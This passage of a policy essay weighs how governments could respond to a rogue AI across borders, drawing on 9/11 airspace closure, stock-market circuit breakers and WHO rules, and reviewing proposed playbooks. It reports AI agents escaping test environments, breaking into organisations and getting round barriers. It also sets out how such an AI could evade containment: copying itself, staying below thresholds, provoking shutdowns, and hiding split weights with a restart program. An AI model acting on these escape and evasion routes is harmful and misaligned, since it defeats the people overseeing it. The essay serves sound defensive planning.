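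Against that background, a Chinese official who received an American request to shut down "infected" data centres in China could reasonably wonder whether the list also reflected which ones Washington wanted idle. Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said that the United States had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). Separating the channel from the chip dispute, as Bessent did in September, keeps the two subjects out of the same meeting, but officials can still connect them.

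The governments may also value the talks for different reasons. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that in the earlier round China treated AI talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had climate talks, while the American side treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk. China suspended the climate talks in 2022 over Taiwan. If it still sees the AI talks the same way, the channel could close during a dispute over Taiwan, when a misread cyberattack would be most dangerous.

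To convince the other that an alert is real, either government may have to reveal how its model works, which software flaws the model exploited or how its spies found out. Triolo told VOA that the channel could stay useful during periods of tension, but that its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. The United States would be especially reluctant to describe a new hacking technique to a country it accuses of hacking American networks. Sharing a fingerprint of the program's files and a list of addresses would reveal less.

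An alert also admits fault, and Chan told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by Khaleej Times, that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", which they are already struggling to build abroad. In October 2026 a research group with roots in California said it had detected a fleet of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent seeking information from a map application. Tencent's AI division replied that some agents had browsed the web in unintended ways while it evaluated other companies' models, and that it had found no deliberate targeting. OpenAI and Anthropic gave similar explanations for their own incidents. Outsiders accepted most of those explanations because the companies published dates, logs or reports by independent investigators. If Tencent's agents had been inside an American power company, officials in Washington would have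 had little more than the company's word that it was an accident.

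## What do emergency powers in aviation, markets and health teach?

The planned incident channel between Washington and Beijing would only carry warnings. Aviation, markets and health have gone further, settling in advance who can act in an emergency or what triggers a response. Air traffic authorities can clear their own country's airspace. American stock exchanges stop trading automatically when prices fall far enough. The head of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare an international emergency, though countries can ignore the advice that follows.

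### Clearing the sky on 11 September 2001

The order to land every civil aircraft over the United States came from a man on his first day in the job. Ben Sliney was the national operations manager at the command center in Herndon, Virginia, from which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) manages traffic across the country. The 9/11 Commission's *Twelfth Public Hearing* (2004) set out the sequence, in Eastern time:

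1. After a second plane hit the World Trade Center at 09:03, the regional center in New York closed its airspace and the one in Boston stopped departures.
2. The command center asked FAA headquarters whether it wanted to stop departures nationwide. At 09:25, while executives were still discussing this, the command center ordered the stop itself.
3. At 09:42 the command center learned from television that a plane had struck the Pentagon. Sliney then ordered all aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport.

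About 4,500 aircraft landed without an accident. The last airliner landed on the US mainland at 14:07, according to aviation news publisher AIN's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was ‘Organized Mayhem’* (2001).

Sliney told the commission that he believed he had the authority to order both the national stop on departures and the landing. Managers stopped departures in smaller areas every day, and he saw the national stop as an extension of the stops already in force. Monte Belger, then the FAA's acting deputy head, agreed. The order to land had no such precedent. Sliney said it came from the advice of his staff, who were "searching for something more to do".

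A written plan for clearing the sky, called SCATANA, had existed since the Cold War. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Implementation of Security Control of Air Traffic and Air Navigation Aids*, it took effect automatically if the military declared an air defence emergency. AIN reports that officials used its main procedures on 11 September without formally invoking it, and that there had been no publicly acknowledged field test since 1962. The earlier tests were also easier than the real event. In 1961, airlines had more than two months' notice before an exercise grounded civil aircraft for 12 hours. The controllers' daily practice in stopping departures and redirecting pilots therefore probably helped them more than the plan did.

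The FAA's hijacking procedure was much more detailed, but it worked badly. It assumed that hijackers would want to land and negotiate, and a request for fighter aircraft had to pass through several levels to the defence secretary's office. The military got at most nine minutes' warning of any of the four hijackings, and only because controllers in Boston bypassed the procedure. At 09:49 the FAA's command center asked headquarters whether to request fighters for the fourth plane. The official who answered didn't know and said everybody had just left the room.

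The FAA could close only American airspace. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, each state may close its own airspace immediately in an emergency, provided it treats all foreign aircraft alike. Other countries then have to handle flights that can no longer reach their destinations. Canada's transport minister, David Collenette, approved the closure of Canadian airspace while travelling back to Ottawa. Cader's *Four Days in September*, written for Canada's transport department, reports that roughly 500 transatlantic flights were on their way. Officials decided that flights with enough fuel should turn back, and relaying the decision took five minutes. They turned back 270 flights and accepted 224, which carried more than 33,000 passengers. (The air traffic control company counted 238 landings, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia.) Many passengers waited on board for 16 hours or more while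 staff checked them and their luggage.

The American order to land all aircraft on 11 September 2001 had no expiry date. Airlines could fly again from 11:00 on 13 September, about 49 hours after the order, but only from airports that had passed an 11-point security check. Many private pilots were still waiting a week later. Airlines, passengers and the Canadian towns that housed stranded travellers bore the first costs. Later that month Congress gave the airlines $5 billion in compensation and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees.

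### Automatic halts in stock markets

On 19 October 1987 the main American share index fell 22.6%. The following year, exchanges adopted market-wide trading halts, known as circuit breakers, to give traders time to take in information, according to IEX, a US stock exchange. The circuit breakers stopped the market only once before 2020, in 1997.

The present rules compare the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with its closing value the day before. People's Pundit Daily (2020) gave the exact levels for 12 March 2020:

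| Fall in the S&P 500 | Index level on 12 March 2020 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2,549.48 | 15-minute halt |
| 13% | 2,385.00 | 15-minute halt |
| 20% | 2,193.10 | No trading for the rest of the day |

The first two levels of the market-wide circuit breakers don't stop trading from 15:25, 35 minutes before the close. Nobody has to judge whether a fall is serious enough to halt trading, because anyone can calculate the levels the evening before. The companies that run the market's shared price feeds announce the halt, and the exchange on which each share is listed then stops trading in it, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The rules cover American shares, options and futures. Even within the United States, the coordinated rules don't apply before the market opens or in extended hours, according to *Market-wide circuit breakers* by the trading firm Optiver.

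Falling prices triggered the 7% halt four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On 9, 12 and 16 March the index fell 7% at or soon after the opening, rose a little after the halt, then closed even lower, according to the law firm Sidley (2020). On 18 March it closed more than 5% down.

Trading halts can be useful without raising prices. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that prices swung more just after trading resumed, but that buyers returned, particularly for the shares that had fallen hardest. It also finds that exchanges reopened at significantly different times despite following the same rule. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts had worked as intended, though the exchanges were assessing their own system. In 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission made permanent a rule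 that exchanges had been piloting.

Canada's market regulator stops all trading in Canada when the American halt begins. It uses a Canadian index to trigger halts only on days when American exchanges are closed. Many large Canadian companies have shares on exchanges in both countries, so sellers could otherwise move to Toronto. No agreement obliges other countries to do the same. London and Frankfurt kept trading during the halts of March 2020, with their own rules for pausing individual shares, so investors who couldn't sell in New York could still sell there. Nobody compensated investors who needed to sell American shares during the 15-minute halts.

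### Health emergencies, where the WHO can only advise

The International Health Regulations are a treaty with 196 parties. It works as follows:

1. A country that detects an unusual health event has 48 hours to assess it. It asks whether the event is serious, whether it is unexpected, whether it could spread abroad and whether it could lead to limits on travel or trade.
2. If the answer to any two of these is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require notice.
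3. If the WHO hears of an event from another source, it asks the country to confirm it, and the country must send at least a first reply within 24 hours.
4. The WHO's director-general consults the country and a committee of experts, then decides whether to declare an international emergency.
5. The director-general issues recommendations, which lapse after three months unless he renews them.

The director-general alone makes the decision in step 4. In July 2022 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox although the committee had split nine to six against it. But the WHO has no authority to compel governments to follow his advice, according to its statement in New Vision, a Ugandan newspaper.

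The start of the Covid-19 pandemic showed how slowly this can go:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | The WHO picks up a public notice from Wuhan's health authority about pneumonia cases |
| 1 January 2020 | The WHO asks China to confirm it |
| 3 January | China reports 44 cases |
| 20 January | China confirms that the virus passes between people |
| 23 January | With the committee evenly divided, Tedros declares no emergency; there are 581 confirmed cases |
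| 30 January | Tedros declares an emergency; there are 7,818 confirmed cases |

The WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency 30 days after the first public sign of the outbreak. Confirmed cases rose more than thirteenfold in the final week, partly because China was testing more people. An independent panel that the WHO set up found that its director-general, Tedros, could have declared the emergency by 22 January. It also found that many governments did little in February, after the declaration, so an earlier one might not have changed much. The legal deadlines add up to only 72 hours. Most of the delay came from incomplete information about how the virus spread and from the emergency committee's hesitation over an all-or-nothing decision.

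Governments could also ignore the advice. On 30 January Tedros recommended against restricting travel, and the next day the United States barred most foreigners who had recently been in China. A country that reports promptly may suffer for it. When South African scientists reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, dozens of countries stopped travel from southern Africa within days. An AI developer or its government would face a similar choice about whether to report a rogue AI early.

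Governments amended the regulations on 1 June 2024. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* lists a new warning level, the "pandemic emergency", and a financing mechanism among the changes. The new level is above the existing one, so it would not have helped in January 2020, when the difficulty was reaching the existing level. Negotiators considered a lower "early action alert" but dropped it. The text that the Council of the EU published includes a more practical change: countries must keep the details of their contact points up to date and confirm them every year.

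The World Health Assembly, in which the WHO's members vote, adopted the amendments in a resolution that recognised each country's right to opt out. Eleven of the 196 parties rejected the amendments and remain under the older rules. The United States was one of the eleven, although its proposals in January 2022 had been the main trigger for the changes. It left the WHO in January 2026.

The Pandemic Agreement of May 2025 passed in committee by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. It gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns or travel bans. Governments postponed the hardest question, how countries that share samples of dangerous pathogens will benefit from the resulting vaccines, to an annex. The agreement is not yet in force and cannot take effect without that annex, according to *WHO delays pandemic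 treaty amid pathogen-sharing dispute* (Ananthan, 2026). In May 2026 the assembly gave negotiators until May 2027, or a special session in 2026, to finish the annex, and countries cannot begin signing the agreement before then, according to the WHO.

### The three designs side by side

| | US airspace in 2001 | US stock markets | International Health Regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Air traffic managers, then the government | Nobody on the day; the rule is automatic | The WHO's director-general |
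| Trigger | Judgement | A fall of 7%, 13% or 20% | Judgement, against a legal definition |
| Reach | One country's airspace | All American exchanges | 196 countries, as advice |
| End | When the government decides | After 15 minutes, or the next trading day | After three months, unless renewed |
| Who bears the cost | Airlines, passengers and host towns; taxpayers later helped the airlines | People who needed to sell | Often the country that reported |
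| What other countries must do | Nothing in law, but they receive diverted flights | Nothing; Canada chooses to follow | Report events, but not follow the advice |

### Which of them the internet resembles

Air traffic control worked on 11 September because controllers could speak to nearly every pilot, and pilots were used to obeying them. Every aircraft would also have had to land within hours even without an order. A cloud company has similar control over its own machines, and in 2011 Egypt's government came close to such control over the country's internet by giving orders to a few providers. Nobody has that control over the internet as a whole. Canada's response is more encouraging, since it closed its airspace and took in foreign flights within hours without any order from Washington. But Canadian officials had watched the attacks on television and were speaking to American officials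 by telephone. A government that received only a list of internet addresses from abroad would have much less evidence to act on.

An automatic halt needs a public number that everyone accepts. The S&P 500 works for stock markets because all trading in the shares in it passes through a limited number of licensed exchanges, which report their prices. No such number exists for a rogue AI. Counting its copies would require access to machines on thousands of networks, and traffic volume, which exposed the Slammer worm, would not reveal a program that sends little data. Numerical triggers are more realistic inside one company, which can measure what its own models are doing.

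Of the three fields, public health is the closest model for coordination between countries. A program that copies itself can turn up anywhere, the first people to know about it may have reasons to keep quiet, and no international body can order anyone to act. One difference makes containment easier: a cloud company can stop a customer's machines worldwide, and no company has that kind of control over a virus. But the International Health Regulations allow 72 hours before the first notification, the same limit as in New York's AI law, and that is too slow for containing a program that copies itself.

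### An adversary that reads the rules

Flight crews in 2001 had instructions to cooperate with hijackers and land the plane, which helped the September 11 hijackers because they meant to fly it into a building. The hijackers also switched off the equipment that identified the aircraft on three of the four planes. Viruses and falling share prices don't plan around emergency rules, but a capable AI could. It could study its opponents' procedures much more thoroughly than the hijackers could, including any that governments had published.

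Published thresholds can change behaviour even when there is no single adversary. In January 2016 China introduced market-wide halts that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market reached both thresholds and closed within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the system that evening. It said investors had rushed to sell before the halt could trap them. A rogue AI that expected a shutdown at a known threshold might hurry to copy itself elsewhere, or stay just below the threshold for as long as it could.

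A rogue AI might also provoke the network shutdown. If it already had copies on many machines, it could wait out the outage while responders lost their phones, email and access to those machines. False signals have triggered emergency measures before. On 9 November 1979 computers at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack because someone had run a training scenario on the live system, and AIN reports that officials began to implement SCATANA. In December 2018 reported drone sightings closed Gatwick airport, near London, for much of two days. EasyJet alone estimated its losses at £15 million, and police never identified anyone responsible.

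How easily an adversary can provoke a halt depends on how hard the trigger is to fake. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. American shares lost about 1% of their value within minutes and then recovered. That was a large effect for one false message, but well short of the 7% fall that halts trading across the market, and pushing the index that far on purpose would normally take an enormous amount of money. Laboratory-confirmed cases of a disease are also hard to fake, though slow to collect. An emailed warning that a rogue AI is loose is easy to forge, so it would be a poor trigger for any broad emergency measure.

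The length of a halt matters too. A 15-minute halt would do little harm if somebody provoked it, but a program could wait for it to end. A long shutdown gives responders more time but does more damage, which gives an attacker more reason to provoke it. American officials avoided part of this problem in September 2001 by reopening airports one by one as each passed its security check, so an attacker could not defeat the shutdown just by waiting for a deadline. Reopening took days, however, and airports are far easier to inspect than millions of computers.

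## What would an international playbook for a rogue AI contain?

Like the emergency rules in aviation, markets and health, an international playbook for a rogue AI would be a written plan that sets out who does what, in what order, and which agreed conditions trigger each measure. No such playbook appears to exist. Researchers have proposed parts of one, and some governments and companies have written guidance for their own country or staff.

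The most contested part is pre-authorization, which is permission granted before an emergency for a named actor to take a defined step. It could save hours, but governments would have to commit before they knew the circumstances.

### What the proposals would have people do

In a RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that AI developers write escalation protocols, rehearse them regularly and prepare quick, flexible containment measures. Governments would agree with developers on a definition of loss of control, track computing resources, protect whistleblowers and consider making incident reports compulsory. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would work with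 both groups to improve coordination between countries. These assignments are sensible, but they don't specify what a carrier's engineer should do with a warning that arrives outside office hours.

Thresholds are the subject of Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. They cover every kind of AI incident, from help with biological weapons to mass manipulation. Whoever assesses an incident works through eight criteria in order:

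1. Was an AI system a cause? If the evidence is incomplete, the incident stays in the process while people investigate.
2. Does it fall in an excluded field? They exclude none, not even the military.
3. Does it meet a condition for immediate escalation? There are three: an AI has given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; the weights of a dangerous model have got out and nobody has confirmed their containment; or the developer lacks a confirmed ability to intervene in, correct or shut down the system.
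4. Is it part of a pattern? Incidents with the same technical cause count together if they happen within about 30 days of each other.
5. Has the harm reached one of the top two levels on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it, or responding to its spread, require action in other countries?
7. Would permanent damage in one country have consequences in others?
8. Was it a near miss that other developers or countries should know about?

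The result is an escalation, which mobilises an international response; an alert, which passes on information or support; or no action. For a rogue AI, the third criterion matters most because it applies before anyone has been hurt. A developer that sees its model's weights leave its systems cannot see what happens next on other people's machines. If it had to wait for confirmed harm, as it mostly would under California's law, the best time to act would probably have passed.

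Gomez and colleagues also recommend assuming the worst plausible degree of permanent harm at first and revising the estimate later. They borrow from environmental economics the idea that when an outcome may be irreversible and information is improving, it is worth giving something up to keep options open. This is a good argument for sending an early alert, which is easy to withdraw, but a weaker one for cutting off networks, which can also do permanent harm.

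Their criteria determine when to call for help, but they leave open who is responsible for responding and under what legal powers. Gruetzemacher offers a scale of responses, with three severity classes:

| Class | Disruption that the incident justifies | Measures against an AI that resists control | Measures after an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One data centre at most | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, releasing a defensive AI | Automatic kill switches, compulsory human checks |
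| 1 | Significant restrictions on infrastructure | Shutting down parts of the network, denying access to computing power, a coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing up national networks |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Switching off power and production, despite catastrophic damage | Shutdowns in several countries, disconnecting infrastructure across borders |

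An accident, in this scheme, might be a group of AI systems reacting to each other faster than people can follow, as trading programs do in a sudden market crash. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers that reset quickly for accidents. He prefers deliberate steps against an AI that works to defeat the response, with a higher authority approving each harsher step. For the largest accidents, he calls for international mechanisms to coordinate simultaneous shutdowns and for protocols, negotiated in advance, to disconnect infrastructure across borders. He drafts neither, and he lists the lack of discussion of international coordination among the paper's main limitations.

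The fullest political proposal is *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues for the British foreign policy institute Chatham House. They think binding international rules on AI are close to impossible now but that a crisis might change this, so governments should prepare "off-the-shelf" agreements in advance. Their model is the 2016 amendment that added a group of refrigerant gases to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. An American-led draft for phasing down those gases was ready years before enough governments supported it. A treaty for an AI crisis would have a fixed core and optional modules, and crossing "red lines" would put particular protocols into effect.

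An agreement that governments sign after a crisis begins would mostly help with the next one, but Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend tools that could help in the first hours. Governments would pass emergency powers that take effect automatically when a defined trigger is met and let officials demand data, impose temporary restrictions and open international channels. AI safety institutes would get a formal role in crises and host rapid-response teams from allied countries. Developers would build kill switches into their systems.

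China already has a national emergency system that could include such measures. Its emergency law divides the work into prevention, early warning, response and recovery, and since February 2025 its national emergency plan has listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, suggest measures for each phase. Companies that rent out computing power would watch for signs of a rogue AI copying itself, with help from the authorities, and could cut off the hardware it needs. Developers would suspend access to the dangerous model, report to regulators and perhaps call in outside experts they had already vetted. Afterwards, investigators would look for the causes without assigning blame, so that staff would speak openly.

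The proposal covers China's domestic arrangements and focuses on prevention, so it does not explain how Beijing would warn another country. But a foreign government could seek help much more easily if China had assigned these roles, because its request could go to an office that already had the power to act.

### Guides and company plans that already exist

The United States has guidance but no playbook. In October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CISA and the National Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices. Critics object that these are written for AI developers, not for the victims of their systems. The events of 2026 support that criticism, since most of the organisations that AI agents broke into did not notice, and Hugging Face did notice but could not tell whose agents they were. A guide for victims would cover which records to keep, which signs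 suggest an AI agent, and whom to call at a developer or cloud company at night.

China's guidance is more detailed about incidents. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, published emergency guidelines for companies that offer generative AI. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. China has also acted quickly to restrict an AI agent. After OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, the central authorities limited its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. This was a much easier case than a program that hides, because the authorities were worried about data security and users had installed OpenClaw themselves.

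AI companies are reportedly drafting contingency plans. Their published safety policies, which usually cover emergency planning, give some idea of what those plans might contain. These policies commit a developer to particular safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, but companies have kept such voluntary promises unevenly. Twenty companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety policies, and Zhang and colleagues report that eight, including all three Chinese signatories, had not done so. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

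Even a good company plan mainly covers the company's own computers. It could set out when staff should stop a model and whom they should inform, but it could not authorise a carrier in another country to do anything. The international playbook would have to begin with the actions that a company has no power to authorise.

### Seven parts, and where the proposals disagree

| Part | What governments and companies would have to settle | State of the proposals |
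|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which event starts the plan, and who can observe it | Several candidates, which conflict |
| Named authority | One office in each country that answers at any hour | AI safety institutes are the leading candidate |
| Actions approved in advance | Which steps need no further permission | Scales of severity, with little detail on carriers |
| Authentication | How a recipient checks an order | Absent from the main recommendations |
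| Time limit | When each measure ends | The proposals conflict |
| Review | Who examines the decision afterwards | Courts, public reporting, inquiries without blame |
| Compensation | Who pays for mistakes | Absent from the main recommendations |

The proposals differ on whether responders should wait for harm before escalating. Gomez and colleagues would escalate as soon as a developer cannot confirm control. Gruetzemacher suggests, as an ideal, a damage threshold for each class of measures, set at roughly the damage that the measures themselves would cause. But a program that copies itself does most of its damage later. If the damage doubled every hour, it would grow from 1% of the threshold to 100% in less than seven hours. It would be better to compare the damage a measure would cause with the damage it is likely to prevent.

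They also differ on how much to automate. Under the Chatham House proposal, a defined trigger would activate emergency powers whatever the cause. Gruetzemacher would mostly reserve automatic measures for accidents, so somebody must first decide whether an incident is an accident. He acknowledges that recognising the difference is very important and that his paper does not explain how to do it. The attack on Hugging Face would have been hard to classify. Before it, OpenAI's staff had seen agents leaving each other messages, which resembles the unplanned coordination in Gruetzemacher's accident category. But the agents also got around barriers people had put in their way.

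The simplest solution is to choose which responses to automate based on how much harm a mistake could do, rather than the AI's supposed intentions. A cloud company could freeze a suspicious account automatically, since it can restore the account in minutes. Disconnecting a region would need a person's approval, whether the cause was an accident or an adversary.

The sharpest conflict is over time limits. An order that expires does less harm if it was forged or mistaken, but Gruetzemacher wants responders to keep up each measure against an adversarial AI until they have verified that the threat is gone. He gives the example of an AI that splits its weights among many household devices and leaves behind a small program that reads the news. When the news suggests that governments are relaxing their measures, the program puts the weights back together and restarts the AI.

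Short, renewable blocks could meet both concerns. A carrier's block might last an hour, and the national authority could extend it for as long as it had fresh evidence that the program was still present. After a day, an extension might need approval from a judge or minister. But this would not work against a dormant copy that left no fresh evidence, so responders would have to search devices after lifting the blocks rather than assume that a quiet network was free of the program.

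The proposals also give authority to different bodies. RAND's recommendations leave the escalation protocols to AI developers, who usually know first but have reason to play down their own failures. Chatham House prefers the AI safety institutes, which understand the models and already have agreements with leading laboratories but don't run emergency services. In the Medicare case, Australia's institute heard nothing for nine days after OpenAI's email arrived. A national response team already receives warnings from abroad, so it may be a better point of contact, with the institute's staff on call to judge the evidence.

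The playbook would have to use methods from other fields for authentication and compensation. Exchanging keys and telephone numbers beforehand would let a recipient check an order in about half an hour. The playbook could cap the requesting government's indemnity to make it affordable, though a hospital's losses might exceed the cap.

### One trigger, hour by hour

The third criterion of Gomez and colleagues could be the basis for a trigger specific enough to test. Suppose a playbook required a developer to alert its national authority if it could not confirm that it had stopped every copy of an escaped agent within one hour of the first sign of escape. The one-hour limit was added for this example. At 20:00 on a Friday, an agent copies its weights out of a laboratory in country A and starts running on a rented machine in country B.

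1. At 23:00 the developer's monitoring system flags unusual traffic, and staff begin to investigate.
2. At midnight they still cannot confirm that they have stopped every copy, so they alert A's authority and send it the addresses they have found and a fingerprint of the program's files.
3. At 00:30 A's authority sends a signed request to its counterparts in every affected country at once.
4. At 01:00 the recipients finish their checks, and cloud companies and carriers apply blocks that they have already agreed to, each lasting one hour.

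The outcome depends mainly on step 1. The table assumes that the program starts as a single copy and does not run out of machines.

| Time until the developer notices | Copies when the blocks start, if they double every hour | Copies when the blocks start, if they double every two days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 32 | 1 |
| 12 hours | 16,384 | 1 |
| 8 days | More than there are machines | About 16 |

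With quick detection, the trigger fires early enough in both cases. But if the first list covers 90% of 32 copies, three survive and multiply back to 32 in about three hours and twenty minutes. The authorities would need a second list that night, and probably a third. If B's authority also had to spend three hours finding a minister before it could act, there would be 256 copies instead of 32. This delay is the main argument for approving the blocks in advance.

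When detection is late, responders have little chance unless the program is slow. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the agents eight days after the attack began. The trigger would have alerted the US government two days before OpenAI told the public, but too late to help Hugging Face.

The trigger also depends on what a company believes about its own systems, which can be wrong. OpenAI resumed its tests two days after it found an intruder on one of its servers in early July, so it evidently believed it was in control. Later that month it reported a complete shutdown while one version of the model was still in use. A playbook should therefore define what counts as confirmation, such as a check of computing records by someone outside the team that ran the test.

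The same trigger would also have sent unnecessary alerts abroad about the stray training run of September 2026. The run was on OpenAI's own computers, but staff needed about two and a half hours to stop it, which is longer than the one-hour limit. A three-hour limit would have avoided this, but in the fast example above it would have left 128 copies instead of 32.

Separating the alert from the block makes false alarms much less harmful. Suppose developers sent 40 such alerts a year and one was a real emergency. If every alert led to a block, 39 blocks would be mistakes. Now suppose a block also required independent evidence, such as a cloud company finding the program's files on one of its machines, and that such evidence appeared in 5% of the false cases. There would then be about two mistaken blocks a year, each lasting an hour. Officials would still receive 39 needless calls, many of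 them at night, and might become slower to answer.

The independent evidence has to come from someone who can look for it. Gomez and Machado stress in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that a trigger is useless unless the person responsible has the data to tell when the condition has been met. Here, a cloud company in B would need the fingerprint and permission to search its customers' machines for it, and a developer might hesitate to share the fingerprint if it revealed something about its model.

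### Abuse by governments

Governments could turn emergency powers against dissidents. To prevent misuse, Wilkinson and colleagues propose judicial limits on these powers and strict transparency. Those safeguards work less well where courts are not independent, and the danger of misuse is greatest there.

A government could use a playbook to silence critics abroad by sending a request to the country that hosts their website. Governments can already silence people at home without one, as Egypt's did in 2011 when it disconnected most of the country from the internet. A playbook can reduce the danger of abuse abroad by allowing requests only against machines that run an identified program, never because of what a site publishes, and by letting every recipient refuse. It could also require each authority to publish its requests within a month or so.

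A determined government might still plant the program on a critic's server and then report it. The recipient should therefore block the program's traffic and, where possible, leave the rest of the server reachable. Experts from a third country could examine the evidence afterwards. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that middle powers such as Switzerland or Singapore could provide neutral venues, and that countries with less capacity could rely on shared forensic facilities. These checks probably make a narrow playbook acceptable, but they would not be enough for one that let a government order a whole network in another country disconnected.

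### Telling the adversary the plan

An AI that read the playbook would know that blocks lasted an hour and what evidence would extend them. Governments could publish who has authority and what limits apply, while keeping telephone numbers, keys and detection methods secret. They could also vary the length of a block within a published maximum, so that the AI could not plan around a known end time.

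Gruetzemacher argues that visible preparation might deter an AI that was considering a takeover, because it would be less certain of success. That could work on an AI that weighs its chances over the long term. But the agents of 2026 seem to have been pursuing the results their training rewarded, and such an agent might ignore a deterrent.

Citizens cannot check powers they know nothing about. If governments must choose between secrecy and openness, it is better to publish the legal limits on those powers, even though an AI will read them. A capable program would probably expect blocks anyway, and the response depends more on speed than on surprise.

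### False alarms and automatic shutdowns

Gomez and colleagues point out that escalating on weak evidence can reduce confidence in the whole process, while waiting for better evidence can let avoidable harm spread. Short blocks and a separate alert ease this trade-off for narrow measures, but they help little with the broadest ones, because an hour without power or internet could be fatal for some people.

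Gruetzemacher accepts that automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for his Class 2 measures, which could affect billions of people. But he suggests that protocols may be needed to make shutdown the default if officials cannot reach the people who control the infrastructure. He also wants circuit breakers to disconnect systems if the breakers themselves are compromised.

Disconnecting by default makes sense for a developer's own models, and OpenAI's Control Room already works this way. Carriers, power companies and other infrastructure that people depend on should keep running by default, because an ordinary fault can also cut people off from their headquarters, as the American outages of November 2026 showed. If operators had shut down whenever they lost contact, a software bug could have become a national emergency.

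### Governments that will not delegate

No government wants a foreign official to decide when to shut down its networks. Wilkinson and colleagues think neither the United States nor China would accept enforceable agreements on AI at present. The United States has no incentive to constrain its own industry by treaty, and China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights.

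Under the playbook, each government could approve its own measures in advance and keep the final decision for itself. If Country A wanted Country B to block certain addresses, A would supply only the request and the evidence. B would already have told its carriers that they may block the listed addresses for an hour, with legal protection, if B's authority confirms the request and the evidence matches. Canada closed its airspace in September 2001 in much the same way, with its own minister making the decision.

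This arrangement is weaker than a binding order, because B's authority could refuse or fail to answer. It would also begin among allies, since Wilkinson and colleagues suggest building rapid-response teams on existing groups such as the EU, the G7, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Neither China nor Russia belongs to any of these groups, so if a program reached Chinese or Russian networks, the teams could not act against it there. The planned incident channel between Washington and Beijing could carry a request to China, but nobody has agreed what China would do with it.

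An alliance-only playbook would still be useful, since it would cover the three largest American cloud companies and many of the world's carriers. Extending it might also be easier than negotiating a broader one from nothing. Past crises give this some support. Wilkinson and colleagues find that the response to the 2008 financial crisis succeeded partly because it built on existing institutions, whereas in the Covid-19 pandemic governments blamed each other and the WHO was too weak to coordinate them.

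### Whether prevention deserves the money

Zhang and colleagues compare their priorities to fire safety, saying they are more interested in building codes that prevent fires than in fire escapes. Vermeer's study for RAND also put prevention first. On this view, officials who draft playbooks would do more good by making sure test environments are sealed.

The argument for prioritizing prevention over a playbook is strong when the two compete for the same people. Better isolation would probably have stopped most of the 2026 incidents, at a small fraction of the cost of coordinating dozens of countries. Prevention also works against an AI too capable for anyone to contain, whereas a playbook may not.

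But prevention depends on every developer taking part, and voluntary promises have a poor record. A developer's current precautions also don't cover a model it published years ago, which others can still run. A playbook is therefore worth having even if prevention is good. A basic one, with a staffed phone line in each country, exchanged keys, a short list of approved steps and a yearly drill, would cost far less than a frontier model.

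Gruetzemacher also proposes that governments strengthen food, medicine and power supplies, so that people could survive a broad shutdown and leaders would be more willing to order one. That would be expensive, but it would help in many other disasters too.

Monitoring that detects an escaping agent within minutes serves both purposes, because it can prevent an incident and the trigger in the example fires too late without it. If money is short, governments and developers should pay for that monitoring first and for the telephones and keys next. Elaborate plans for cutting off regions or power grids can wait until the narrow steps have worked in a drill.
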